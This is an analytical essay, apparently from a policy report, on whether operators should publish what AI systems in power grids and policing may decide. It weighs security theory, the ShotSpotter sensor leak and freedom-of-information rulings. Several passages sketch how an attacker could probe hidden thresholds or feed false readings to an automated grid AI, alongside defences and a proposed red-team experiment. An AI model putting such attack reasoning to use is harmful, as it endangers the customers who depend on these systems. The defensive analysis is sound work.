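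Supporters of restricted disclosure reply that the law can force a regulator to reach a decision and publish it. The 2026 regulation places such duties on the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises certain AI systems directly. When a national authority asks it to investigate one of these systems, the Office must announce within four months whether it will act and, if not, explain why. It may bring in independent auditors. If it finds a breach, it must publish the decision, including the names of the parties and any penalty. It seems to have the same duty when it closes a case without finding a breach.

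Deadlines work well against silence and delay. If a regulator must publish its verdict on the invented operator by 31 March and doesn't, a journalist can report the failure without seeing any confidential documents. Deadlines do much less against capture, since a captured regulator can publish a favourable verdict on time. Delayed release is a better remedy for capture, because officials who know that outsiders will read the file in five years have a reason to be careful now.

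The European AI Office's duties do not extend to power grids, however. The regulation leaves oversight of safety components in critical infrastructure to national authorities, even when one company built both the system and the general-purpose AI model behind it. A country that wants its grid regulator to meet deadlines and publish its verdicts has to require this in its own law.

Even a prompt and honest verdict is of little use to customers who do not know what the system was allowed to do. Suppose an auditor certifies that the invented system stayed within its authority all year. That is reassuring if the system may disconnect at most a tenth of customers, but the certificate would be just as true, and would protect nobody, if the operator had authorised it to disconnect everyone. Confidential review can replace publication for thresholds, sensor sites, code and unfixed faults, but customers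 cannot interpret a public verdict on whether a system kept to its authority unless the authority level is public too.

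## Does knowing what an AI may decide help an attacker?

If publishing an AI system's authority level made a damaging attack much easier, an operator would have good reason to hide it, even if customers would find it useful. Nobody appears to have measured whether it does make attacks easier, so the answer has to come from theory and from cases where other kinds of secrets became public.

### Swire's model of disclosure

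Computer security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Peter Swire (2004), a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to work out when each is right. He considered how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, for example by teaching them to fix a weakness. The combinations give four cases, shown here with simple examples.

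| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: the design of a good cipher | Public domain: the address of a town hall |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a warning to banks about a new fraud | Military: the position of a warship |

The value of hiding a defence depends on how well the hidden feature stops a first attack, how many times attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and share with others, and how quickly the defender can change the feature. Swire rates these factors only as high or low. A covered pit on the path to a fort may stop the first attackers, but survivors will warn the next group, and digging a new pit takes time. A firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic, benefits less from secrecy because attackers can test it repeatedly with almost no effort.

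An attacker who can make repeated attempts can discover a secret quickly. Suppose a hidden setting has 1,000 possible values, and each attempt reveals whether the true value is higher or lower. One attempt leaves about 500 possibilities, but ten are enough to find the value, because each attempt can halve the possibilities and 2^10 is 1,024.

Swire concludes that disclosure mostly helps attackers when defenders know whom they can trust and have commanders who can order a fix. It helps defenders more when many separate users need the information and nobody can reach them all privately. A single grid operator is closer to the first case because it can brief its own engineers in confidence. A supplier whose AI product runs in hundreds of small water companies may be closer to the second.

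The security specialist Dave Aitel rejected Swire's view that computer security and physical security need not differ. Aitel (2004) pointed out that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone hacks them. This makes secrecy less dependable, because an operator that cannot detect attackers' tests does not know when its secret has stopped protecting it.

In *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, another reader, Byrden (2004), objected to the assumption that disclosure means revealing every detail. Applying the model separately to each fact avoids that problem.

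### A permission, a threshold and a sensor site

The hypothetical grid operator could disclose that its AI may disconnect a tenth of customers without approval, what exact reading triggers a disconnection, or where an instrument takes that reading. Swire's factors give different results for each.

| Factor | Permission to act alone | Trigger threshold | Sensor site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does secrecy stop a first attack? | Hardly | Often, because the attacker has to guess | Only if the sensor is out of sight |
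| How many attempts can attackers make? | They can watch the system act without attacking it | Few on a grid | Any number of visits, if the sensor is in public view |
| How much do they learn and share? | One fast disconnection can reveal it to everyone affected | A little from each attempt | One photograph reveals it to everyone |
| How quickly can the operator change it? | Quickly for slow tasks, hardly at all for very fast ones | Quickly, but within a narrow range | Slowly and at some cost |

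Hiding an AI's permission to disconnect power would do little to stop an attack. Someone who fooled the system into detecting a shortage would cause the same blackout whether or not they had read about that permission. Outsiders can also infer the permission from events, since no engineer could have approved a disconnection that came two seconds after a power station failed.

A threshold is more useful to an attacker. Someone who doesn't know it may create a disturbance that is too small to trigger anything but still alerts the staff. Disturbing a grid is also difficult and conspicuous, so an attacker may get only one attempt. A bank would find it much harder to hide the limit above which its software blocks a payment, because a fraudster can test the limit with many small payments.

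Keeping a sensor's location secret is more useful in a locked substation, where the sensor can stay hidden for years, than on a street light, where any passer-by can see it. Moving sensors is slow, so a leak does lasting damage, which is a good reason to keep hidden sites secret.

Publishing what the AI may decide also helps defenders more than publishing a sensor's address. An employee, a neighbouring grid company or a customer with medical equipment might notice that the limit on the AI is too generous. Few outsiders could use a sensor's address to make the system safer.

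### RAND's test of public maps

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies restricted some of the maps and location data on their websites in case terrorists used them. *Mapping the Risks* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) examined how much such data would help an attacker. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried out the study for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the US military and intelligence services.

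The researchers imagined attacks on a range of American targets and worked out what information each attack would require. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 offices, programmes and projects that offered location data to the public. From that data they picked the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to be sensitive.

They rated each dataset on whether it would help someone choose a target or plan an attack, and on whether that person could get similar information elsewhere. For the second rating they gathered more than 300 alternative sources, including companies, universities, state governments and private citizens.

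| Rating | Share of the 629 datasets | Number of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | Under 6% | At most 37 |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | Under 1% | At most 6 |
| Essential to an attack | None | 0 |

These numbers are low for a sample chosen to contain the most sensitive material. By the time of publication, agencies had withdrawn the few datasets in the second row or put them behind passwords.

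However, the study left out classified information and anything that agencies withheld under freedom-of-information law for security reasons. It also did not test the mosaic effect, in which someone creates new information by combining sources. The ratings were the researchers' own judgements. RAND did not rule out that public data could help an attacker.

RAND researchers recommended that officials first ask whether information would be useful to an attacker, and then whether the attacker could get it elsewhere, including by looking at the site. If it is both useful and hard to get, officials should weigh the security gained by restricting it against the harm to the public. People who live near a gas pipeline, for example, need to know where it is. RAND acknowledged that nobody had a good way to quantify that harm.

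RAND also wanted the federal government to make agencies' decisions more consistent, develop a fuller version of the method, and advise the states and companies that face similar choices.

RAND found that information for choosing a target was abundant, so restricting it would seldom hold an attacker back, while detailed, current information for planning an attack was scarce. This distinction is useful for AI. Knowing an AI's authority level mainly helps an attacker choose a target, but knowing its thresholds and the positions of hidden sensors helps with planning, which supports withholding those details.

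RAND made an exception for information that reveals a weakness few people know about, such as a point in a power grid that much of the supply must pass through. A cautious operator could argue that an AI action with no human review is that kind of weakness. The argument is reasonable if a single false reading can trigger the action, but much weaker if other safeguards have to fail first.

The result of the second filter depends on the system. Anyone can learn from Swissgrid's website that its autopilot buys balancing energy without approval, so repeating this in another document would add almost nothing. But an outsider would have struggled to find out how the live face-recognition alerts in New Orleans worked before reporters exposed them.

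### Gaming a system and attacking it

Some of the behaviour operators fear is gaming, in which people change their own conduct to avoid detection or get a better decision. The system still works as designed. An attacker instead damages the system, deceives it into acting wrongly or takes control of it.

People have both gamed and attacked the cameras that the US company Flock sells for reading vehicle number plates. The company has more than 120,000 of them across the country, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Flock fear* describes websites where volunteers map the cameras, including one that helps drivers game the system by planning routes around them. The New Republic's *The Nationwide Revolt Against Flock Safety Cameras* covers an attack in Eugene, Oregon, where vandals cut down three cameras.

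The vandalism of Flock cameras is a reason to doubt that publishing sensor locations is harmless. 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* reports that police intelligence centres have told officers about online talk of destroying the cameras and about devices that could locate them. But the cameras stand beside public roads, so vandals can find them without a map. The attacks show that people who object to a visible system may attack it, but not how much the maps helped them.

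Economists and computer scientists study gaming by comparing its reward with the money and effort it takes. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues model an institution that announces a rule and people who then decide whether to change their own data to get a better result. A driver who would pay $5 to avoid a camera will take a detour that costs $3 in time and fuel, but not one that costs $8. The institution can sometimes write the rule to account for this behaviour instead of keeping the rule secret.

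Legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game a disclosed algorithm in fewer situations than companies and governments claim, so gaming is less often a good reason for secrecy. Whether people can game an algorithm depends on how easily they can change what it measures, and on whether the change would lead to a wrong decision.

Suppose the invented operator spared any home that declared it had medical equipment. Some customers would lie, so the operator would need to check the declarations. If it instead spared factories that cut their own demand during a shortage, a factory could game the rule only by doing what the operator wanted. Customers would gain nothing in either case from knowing whether an engineer approves the list. Gaming is therefore a reason to be careful about disclosing some criteria, thresholds and sensor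 sites, but rarely an authority level.

### The 2024 leak of gunshot-sensor locations

In February 2024, WIRED reported on a leaked list of the microphones that ShotSpotter uses to detect gunfire. The list covered 25,580 sensors, according to *See Where Milwaukee's Secret ShotSpotter Sensors Are* (Jannene, 2024). The leak is a rough test of what happens when a system's sensor locations become public against its owner's will.

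Milwaukee police had refused earlier requests for the sensor locations, arguing that disclosure would make it harder to respond to crime and would endanger residents who had a sensor on their property (Wisconsin Examiner, *Privacy advocates respond to leaked data of ShotSpotter gunshot detection*, 2024). SoundThinking, which runs ShotSpotter, also called publishing the locations a security and operational risk.

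The company kept the list from many of its own customers. Its engineers choose the exact sites, and according to SoundThinking's *Overview of Community Privacy Protections* (2026), one safeguard for residents is that police cannot see a database of those sites. Detroit police did not have the locations, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *'ShotSpotter' sensor locations leaked, critics allege discrimination*. However, police in St. Louis County told the Riverfront Times that they knew where their sensors were.

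The list gave the public its first detailed picture of the system's coverage. More than 12 million Americans lived in a neighbourhood with at least one sensor, and nearly 70% of them were Black or Latino. In Milwaukee, the sensors covered the areas with the most shootings but not parts of the north-west side where shootings were also common. Techdirt's *Leaked Data Details The Reach And Breadth Of ShotSpotter's Gunshot Detection Systems* reported that nearly a tenth of the sensors on the list were broken or out of service.

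The leak also let reporters check official statements. San Diego's contract with ShotSpotter ended in 2021, and its police department said the equipment had been inoperable since then. South Side Weekly, a Chicago newspaper that worked with WIRED, found about 30 active sensors in San Diego on the leaked map. Emails showed that the company had given the city's police information about a shooting a month after the contract ended. The active sensors were mostly near a university with its own police force, so they do not prove that the city's police were still receiving alerts.

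The list was incomplete in at least one city. Axios' *Cleveland's mapped ShotSpotter sensors were from pilot before citywide expansion* (2024) reported that the list showed sensors in only one of Cleveland's five police districts, although the company had by then installed them in all five. Anyone who relied on it to avoid detection there would have been misled.

WIRED agreed not to disclose individual sensor sites, but a blogger explained in computer.rip's *listening in on the neighborhood* (2024) that readers could still recover the exact positions from the published map. The blogger visited some of the sensors and found them in plain view on street lights. Keeping the locations of these sensors secret had only delayed the discovery of something anyone could see by walking around.

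No public report appears to link the leak to a damaged sensor, a threatened resident or a shooting that escaped detection. The company continued to warn of danger that spring while it pursued two former employees in court, but it mentioned no actual harm in its statements to reporters.

This is only moderate evidence that the secrecy was unnecessary. Neither the company nor the police would want to publicize successful sabotage, and staff might mistake a damaged sensor for an ordinary fault. Gaming would be even harder to detect, because a gunman who moved a few streets to avoid the microphones would leave no sign that he had read a map. Researchers could look for such a shift by comparing hospital records of gunshot wounds on each side of the coverage boundary before and after the leak.

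The company also had commercial reasons for secrecy. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a sequel to his model, Swire separates an organisation's security motive from its wish to beat competitors. A supplier could lose contracts over a map of broken sensors and uneven coverage, even if the map was useless to criminals. A regulator who hears that disclosure would be "dangerous" therefore needs to know who would be harmed.

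SoundThinking publishes how it decides on alerts. At least three sensors must detect a sudden, sharp sound at the same time before employees review it. The company evidently thinks it can reveal this without endangering the system, even though it fought to keep the sensor sites secret.

### How a known authority level could help

Knowing an AI system's level of authority could still help an attacker in some circumstances. If a published statement reveals that no human reviews an action, the attacker knows they only have to deceive the system. If the system acts unless a person vetoes it, the attacker knows that distracting or overloading that person might let a harmful action through. If the system only gives advice, the attacker knows that a human decision is the last obstacle.

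Knowing what an AI may decide helps an attacker most when the attacker can already influence what the system detects. Suppose the invented operator's AI relied on a single instrument and could disconnect any number of customers. A statement that the AI acts alone would then point attackers towards a very serious weakness, although the weakness would exist even if the operator withheld the statement.

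An independent check removes most of this advantage. The operator could require a second measurement before any disconnection, from equipment that the AI does not control and that an intruder could not alter by the same route. If the two measurements disagreed, conventional relays would take over. An attacker who knew that no engineer approves the disconnection would still have to falsify both measurements at once.

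Limiting what the AI can do reduces the remaining risk. If separate equipment enforces the cap of a tenth of customers, taking over the AI does not let an attacker exceed it. The operator can also limit how often the system acts and practise restoring power quickly. These measures also protect customers against accidental errors, so the operator should want them whatever it publishes.

Publishing the safeguards in general terms might even deter some attackers, as a burglar alarm sign can. Swire lists deterrence among the possible effects of disclosure. The operator could state that an independent measurement must confirm every shortage but keep the instrument's location secret.

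Even with good safeguards, attackers could compare operators' statements to choose a target. Regulators could reduce that risk by setting a common upper limit on what AI may decide, which would leave fewer differences to exploit. An operator that cannot yet add an independent check has a reasonable case for delaying publication, but only if it sets a fixed date for adding the check.

### Evidence that would settle the question

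A controlled experiment could directly measure how much disclosure helps attackers. Teams of professional security testers would attack a simulated power grid, and every team would receive the same public information. Half the teams, chosen at random, would also receive a statement of the AI's authority level. The researchers would compare how often each group caused a blackout, how long the attacks took to cause one and how many customers lost power.

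A third group should receive the exact thresholds as well. Those ought to help, so if this group did no better than the others, the experiment would probably be too insensitive to detect any uplift. The researchers should also repeat the test on a grid with an independent check. If the authority statement helped teams only on the grid without the check, the right response would be to add the check.

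A small experiment could easily miss a modest effect. If the statement raised the success rate from 30% to 60%, about 40 teams in each group would usually be enough to detect it. A rise from 30% to 40% would require about 350 teams in each. Few organisations could hire that many human teams, although AI agents could make some of the attempts in a simulator.

Real operators could supply evidence that a simulation can't. If regulators required companies to publish their AI systems' authority levels on different dates, researchers could compare attempted intrusions at companies that had and had not yet published. Regulators should assign the dates at random, because companies that volunteer to go first may also have the best security.

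Investigators of real attacks could also record whether the intruder knew what the AI was allowed to do, where they learned it, and whether it affected their choice of target. A regulator could publish yearly totals without naming the companies.

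## Who should judge a security claim: freedom-of-information law in practice

Nobody has measured how much an attacker gains from knowing an AI system's authority level, so someone has to judge the danger. The body that holds the information usually judges first. It knows the system best, but it may have something embarrassing to hide. Freedom-of-information laws let that body refuse a request and let someone else review the refusal. The value of the review depends on what the body has to prove.

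### The tests a refusal must pass

Some exemptions cover a whole category of information. Exemption 3 of the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers anything that another federal law specifically protects, such as critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII). A judge decides only whether that other law qualifies and whether the record falls within it. Legislators have already decided that releasing such records is harmful, so a requester gains little by arguing that the public needs a particular record.

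A harm test requires evidence about the particular release. Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, section 31 exempts information if disclosure would, or would be likely to, prejudice law enforcement. Section 38 applies the same test to danger to anyone's health or safety. "Likely" here means a real and significant risk, which can be well below 50%. The Upper Tribunal's *Ecotricity Group Limited v The Information Commissioner* (2026), a dispute about pig culling, covers the usual steps: identify the interest at stake, decide whether disclosure would cause it real harm, and assess how likely that is. Section 24 instead applies if secrecy is "required" to safeguard national security. A minister can certify this, and the certificate is conclusive unless a tribunal overturns it.

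In the UK, all three sections also carry a public-interest test, so even a body that proves disclosure would cause harm must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater. Suppose the law applied to the invented grid operator, and publishing its AI's authority level would slightly raise the risk of attack. A tribunal could still order publication if it gave more weight to customers' interest in knowing who decides to disconnect them. European Union institutions do not apply such a test to public security. Article 4(1)(a) of Regulation 1049/2001, which governs access to their documents, requires them to refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security.

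US law requires the agency to prove that it may withhold a record, and a judge decides the question afresh. The agency can often meet this burden with a detailed sworn statement from an official, which a requester who has never seen the record can rarely contradict. Since 2016, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure.

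An agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so a network diagram in a technical file would not justify withholding the whole file.

Judges can check security claims by reading the disputed document in private. The requester cannot see it, so there may be nobody present who can challenge the official's account. UK tribunals have a similar closed procedure. In *Mr Peter Wilson v The Information Commissioner* (2026), the Upper Tribunal set aside an earlier decision partly because the lower First-tier Tribunal had not properly explained this procedure to Wilson, so he could not make an informed choice about whether to ask for a hearing. In *Louis Backwell v The Information Commissioner*, the First-tier Tribunal said that it decides for itself which exemptions apply, instead of only reviewing how the Information Commissioner, the UK regulator,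 reached a decision.

A public body can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that it holds the information. This is reasonable when the answer would reveal a secret, such as whether the police have a file on a particular suspect. But for AI, such a refusal can hide the existence of a whole system.

The First-tier Tribunal rejected a refusal of this kind in *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025). Thomas Elsbury had asked the UK tax authority about its use of AI in checking claims for research tax relief. The authority first admitted it held relevant information, then refused to confirm or deny it, arguing that an answer could help fraudsters. The tribunal found little evidence for this and thought the silence damaged taxpayers' trust. It ordered the authority to say whether it held the information, which is a smaller step than releasing it.

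Courts have ruled on few requests for information about AI. One 2025 case concerned a tax relief, and the Spanish ruling on BOSCO, from the same year, concerned a bill discount. For AI in policing, emergency services and utilities, older rulings on security plans are the best guide to how a judge might reason. The three legal systems would treat such a request differently.

| | US Exemption 7(F) | UK sections 31 and 38 | EU public security exception |
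|---|---|---|---|
| What the body must show | A law-enforcement record whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone | Disclosure would cause harm, or would be likely to | Disclosure would undermine public security, in a foreseeable way |
| Can the public interest override it? | No | Yes | No |
| Who reviews the refusal | A judge, who decides afresh but defers to officials on national security | The Information Commissioner, then a tribunal that decides afresh | The EU's General Court, which looks mainly for clear errors |

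### Milner and the end of a broad exemption

For thirty years, American agencies could easily withhold security information under Exemption 2 of FOIA. The exemption covers an agency's internal rules on personnel, but lower courts had stretched it to include any internal record that could help someone break the law, a reading lawyers called "High 2".

Glen Milner, who lived near Puget Sound in Washington State, asked the US Navy for maps and data on the safe distances around explosives at a local depot. The Navy used this information to design its storage, but residents could also use it to see how far an accidental explosion might reach. The Navy refused, arguing that disclosure would threaten the base and the surrounding community.

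The Supreme Court ruled against the Navy on 7 March 2011, by eight votes to one according to SCOTUSblog's *Milner v. Department of the Navy*. The majority held that Exemption 2 covers only personnel matters. Justice Kagan's opinion in *Milner v. Department of Navy* left the lower court to consider Exemption 7, and did not decide that the maps were safe to publish. She noted that the government could ask Congress for help if the existing exemptions did not protect vital national interests. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* then suggested other exemptions that agencies might use.

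To withhold records, agencies now had to meet more specific conditions. They could persuade Congress to protect a new category, which Exemption 3 would then cover. Exemptions 7(E) and 7(F) apply only to records compiled for law enforcement. 7(E) protects techniques, procedures and some guidelines for investigations or prosecutions, while 7(F) protects records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or safety of "any individual". In a separate opinion in Milner's case, Justice Samuel Alito argued that law enforcement includes preventing crime and keeping places secure. On that reading, many emergency plans could qualify.

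### A protocol for shutting down mobile networks

After bombs exploded on London's transport system in July 2005, US authorities cut mobile phone service in four New York road tunnels without warning the phone companies or the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a published review by the presidential advisory committee on telecommunications (NSTAC), described the disorder that followed. In March 2006 the government approved a single process for future shutdowns, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303).

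The protocol was secret, but the review disclosed much about who makes the decisions under it. State homeland security advisers, people they designate, or officials at a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) operations centre decide whether to shut down phone service. A federal coordinating centre confirms that the request is genuine, asks questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the phone companies. The shutdown may cover one tunnel or an entire metropolitan area. A similar process restores service.

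Public interest grew in August 2011, when officials of BART, a rail system in the San Francisco area, cut mobile service in four stations for three hours. They were trying to prevent a protest over a fatal shooting by a BART police officer. In July 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked DHS for the protocol, any instructions for carrying it out, and the full list of questions.

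Years later, DHS told the Supreme Court that BART had acted outside SOP 303. EPIC's lawyers Rotenberg, Butler and Tran replied in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* that this only made it more important for the public to see the policy on lawful shutdowns.

DHS at first claimed it could find no such records. EPIC filed an administrative appeal and then sued in February 2013. A second search found SOP 303, which contained everything EPIC had requested. That June, DHS released a version with almost all the text blacked out. Readers could see a sentence on the protocol's purpose, some headings and the title of an appendix.

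James Holzer, a senior DHS official, said in a sworn statement that a person who read the protocol could learn how officials verify a shutdown request and then impersonate one of them. The impostor might stop a shutdown, or restore service too early, so that someone could set off a bomb by phone.

### Two rulings on danger to unnamed people

EPIC initially won in November 2013, when Judge Boasberg (2013), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, ordered DHS to release everything except officials' names and contact details. He accepted that the protocol had a law-enforcement purpose, but held that Exemption 7(E) covers methods of investigation and prosecution, not protective measures such as a shutdown. He rejected as "too little, too late" DHS's argument that stopping a bomb also preserves evidence.

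On Exemption 7(F), Boasberg held that DHS had to identify the people in danger with some precision. Here they were the people near an unexploded bomb, who could be anyone in the United States. Courts had previously let agencies withhold flood maps of the land below dams, but releasing those maps would have endangered a definite group, the people living downstream. Boasberg reasoned that if "any individual" had no limit, the group could grow from 300 million Americans to everyone on Earth.

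Boasberg did not think the protocol was harmless. He pointed out that the government could classify it or ask Congress to exempt it, and he suspended his order so that DHS could do either or appeal.

DHS appealed and won in February 2015. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Rogers (2015) wrote for a unanimous court that "any individual" means anyone, since Congress could have written "any specifically identified individual" and did not. Nobody could have named the victims of the London bombings in advance, yet they were plainly in danger. She also accepted that DHS would find it hard to classify the protocol, because phone companies and state officials need to use it.

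Rogers has the better argument about unnamed people. A danger is just as real when nobody can predict its victims, as would be the case in a blackout. But Boasberg was right that without some limit, the exemption could cover almost any security document. A better limit would be the strength of the link between disclosure and harm. The words "could reasonably be expected" already allow judges to test that link, provided they examine it closely.

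The appeals court did not examine it very closely. Rogers wrote that "the element of trust takes over" once a knowledgeable official has given a specific enough sworn statement. She added, quoting an earlier ruling, that the government would "ordinarily" be able to satisfy Exemption 7(F) for emergency plans and similar documents about critical infrastructure. A federal agency could therefore start with a strong advantage in court if, for security purposes, it had compiled a description of what an AI system may decide.

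Rogers also declined to weigh the danger against the public's interest in the protocol, because in her view Congress had already done so when it wrote the exemptions. Rotenberg and colleagues objected that public safety was a reason for disclosure as well as for secrecy. A shutdown stops people from calling 911, and the US communications regulator had warned that devices which block mobile signals can do the same. Under Exemption 7(F), only the danger from releasing a record counts, whereas a UK tribunal applying section 38 would also have to consider the danger from keeping it secret.

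### What DHS finally released

The appeals court sent the case back for Boasberg to decide whether DHS could release any harmless parts. On 6 July 2015, DHS gave him a complete copy to read in private and released a new redacted version that included some previously withheld text. He required nothing more, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*. In January 2016, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (EPIC, 2016). DHS had won the main argument, but Boasberg still awarded EPIC $20,145.04 in legal fees.

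Throughout the dispute, anyone could read who may order a shutdown, who checks the order and how large an area it may cover, and Rogers repeated much of this in her ruling. Holzer's main concern was the method of proving that an order is genuine. That method is more like a password than an authority level, but the protocol is much harder to keep secret or replace than a password because many phone companies and state officials hold it.

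The published facts were also enough for serious criticism. Bankston (2012) used them to object that no court reviews a shutdown before or after, and that phone users receive no notice or chance to challenge it. He could make this argument without knowing how officials identify themselves on the phone.

The list of questions is a harder case. It helps define the conditions for a shutdown, which are part of decision authority, but an impostor who knew the questions could prepare convincing answers. DHS could have met both concerns by stating the conditions in general terms, such as a credible threat from a phone-triggered bomb, and withholding the exact questions. The invented grid operator could similarly publish which engineer may stop a disconnection but withhold how the control room confirms that engineer's identity.

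### The mosaic argument in court

Holzer described a direct use for the secret text, but agencies often rely on the mosaic effect instead. American courts have long accepted this argument in intelligence cases. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the Central Intelligence Agency to withhold the names of institutions that had taken part in a secret research programme, because outsiders might use them to identify individual researchers.

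In 2002, two appeals courts disagreed about the argument in cases about the public's right to attend deportation hearings. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government closed the hearings of people it considered of special interest. It argued that even minor details could help terrorists reconstruct the investigation. The court in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* accepted this, but the court in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* rejected it, partly because the same reasoning could justify closing any hearing.

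EU judges have accepted a more specific version of this argument. In *Izuzquiza and Semsrott v Frontex* (2019), two campaigners sought the names, flags and types of the ships that Frontex, the EU's border agency, had used in a Mediterranean operation. Frontex refused, arguing that smugglers could combine this information with public ship-tracking services to locate its patrols. The General Court upheld the refusal.

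In the Frontex case, a reviewer could check the claim by entering a ship's name in a tracking service, but nobody can check a claim that a fact might be dangerous when combined with something unspecified. The hypothetical operator's fourteen facts can form 16,369 combinations of two or more, and the operator could always suggest that one of them is dangerous. It can make this argument however little or much is already public, because it can describe the requested fact as either the first piece of the mosaic or the last.

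To make a mosaic claim testable, the body should have to show:

- which other facts complete the mosaic, and where an attacker could find them
- what the combination reveals that the other facts do not reveal without the requested one
- how an attacker could use that knowledge
- why withholding a different piece would not prevent the harm.

A court-appointed expert could test the second point by giving two groups of analysts the public material and only one group the disputed fact. If both groups reached the dangerous conclusion equally often, withholding the fact would achieve very little. This test would be too much work for every request but reasonable for a dispute that affects a whole industry. If the mosaic includes sensitive facts, the judge and the expert could read them in private.

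The last point is particularly useful for AI. Suppose the invented operator argues that its authority level is dangerous in combination with the exact reading that triggers a disconnection, because an attacker who had both would know how to cut off up to 200,000 customers before anyone could object. Since the attacker needs both, the operator should withhold the one that matters less to the public. If the reading is still secret, the operator can withhold it and publish the authority level. FERC clearly identified its pieces of information in the Mabee lawsuit, but it left open whether the details in an old notice were more useful to the public than the company's name.

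### How Fish Legal reached private water companies

All these tests apply only if a law covers the body that receives the request. US FOIA covers federal agencies, so it usually does not cover a private utility's documents unless an agency holds a copy. The UK's Freedom of Information Act covers public bodies and anything their suppliers hold on their behalf, but not most privately owned utilities. Regulation 1049/2001 covers only EU institutions. A private grid company can therefore often refuse a request without giving a reason, and the requester has nobody to appeal to.

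Asking the regulator instead may not work. In England and Wales, section 206 of the Water Industry Act generally makes it a crime to disclose information obtained under the Act about a particular business unless that business consents.

Environmental law has partly closed this gap in the UK. The Environmental Information Regulations 2004 cover private organisations that carry out "functions of public administration". In 2009 Fish Legal, the legal arm of an anglers' association, asked United Utilities and Yorkshire Water about discharges, clean-up operations and emergency overflows. Emily Shirley asked Southern Water whether the sewers in her village could cope with a planned development. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2015), all three companies said the regulations did not apply to them.

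The Information Commissioner and the First-tier Tribunal agreed with the companies. The Upper Tribunal referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2013, that court gave national courts two tests, as the law firm Bevan Brittan explains. One is whether the company has special powers beyond those of ordinary private parties. The other is whether a public authority controls how the company provides its environmental services.

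In 2015 the Upper Tribunal decided that the water companies had special powers. They could seek compulsory purchase of land, enter private property to survey and drill, and impose hosepipe bans backed by criminal fines. An ordinary business would have to negotiate with landowners and could not create a criminal offence. The companies complained that answering requests would be an intolerable burden. The tribunal replied that the burden did not affect their legal status, and noted that nobody had shown any such problem at the publicly owned water bodies in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

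Landmark Chambers' *Water and sewage companies found to be public authorities* predicted wide effects on electricity, gas, rail and telecoms companies, because they can hold similar powers. Progress has been slower than this suggested. *Transparency after Fish Legal* argues that the tests for public authority status set a high threshold that relatively few other private bodies have met.

Fish Legal sent an information request to the EDF subsidiary that is building the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, and the company replied that it was not a public authority. In June 2026, the Upper Tribunal dismissed the company's appeal in *NNB Generation Company (HPC) Ltd v Information Commissioner* (2026). The company can compulsorily acquire land, enter property, carry out street works and act as a harbour authority. Local Government Lawyer's *Hinkley Point C subsidiary must comply with environmental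 information rules, UTT rules* reports that the judge asked whether such powers gave it "a practical advantage". The company then had to answer the request or rely on a specific exception, unless it obtained permission to appeal.

Many electricity network companies have comparable powers over land, so the ruling should make it harder for them to claim that the regulations do not apply. Even if the regulations do apply, the companies would have to release only environmental information. This includes information about measures likely to affect water, air or land, so it would almost certainly cover the authority of an AI system that decides when to discharge sewage into a river. It is less certain to cover the authority of a grid system, but the Court of Appeal interpreted the term broadly in *Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy v Information Commissioner and Henney* (2017).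 It held that a review of the data and communications part of Britain's smart meter programme was environmental information, because the programme as a whole was meant to affect energy use.

If the regulations apply, a company that fears an attack can rely on an exception for public safety. It must show that disclosure would adversely affect public safety, and that the public interest in secrecy outweighs a presumption in favour of release. The Commissioner and the tribunal can then review its decision, as they would a government department's.

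Suppliers of gunshot detectors or face-recognition cameras are unlikely to have special powers or hold much environmental information, so a UK resident who wants to know what such a system may decide has to ask the police force that uses it. The force can be required to obtain documents the supplier holds for it, but not the supplier's own records.

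## Do public algorithm registers produce accountability?

A freedom-of-information request is of little use to people who don't know that a system exists. Algorithm registers are meant to solve this problem by having public bodies list the AI and algorithmic systems they use, with standard facts about each, whether or not anyone has asked. The UK, the Netherlands, the United States and Canada all have national registers. Their results so far offer some evidence on whether publishing these facts achieves anything that a regulator couldn't by reading them in private.

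### Human control in a British record

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that British public bodies fill in and publish on a government website. It dates from November 2021, and ministers made it compulsory for central government in February 2024. The UK government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), divides each record into a short summary for the general public and a longer part for readers such as journalists and campaigners.

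The longer part gives the job title of a "senior responsible owner", ideally someone accountable for how staff use the tool and not only for its technical delivery. One group of fields covers how the tool fits into the decision process, what it shows staff, what people decide and review, how often staff use it, what training they need, and how someone can appeal. The guidance suggests about 150 words for all of this.

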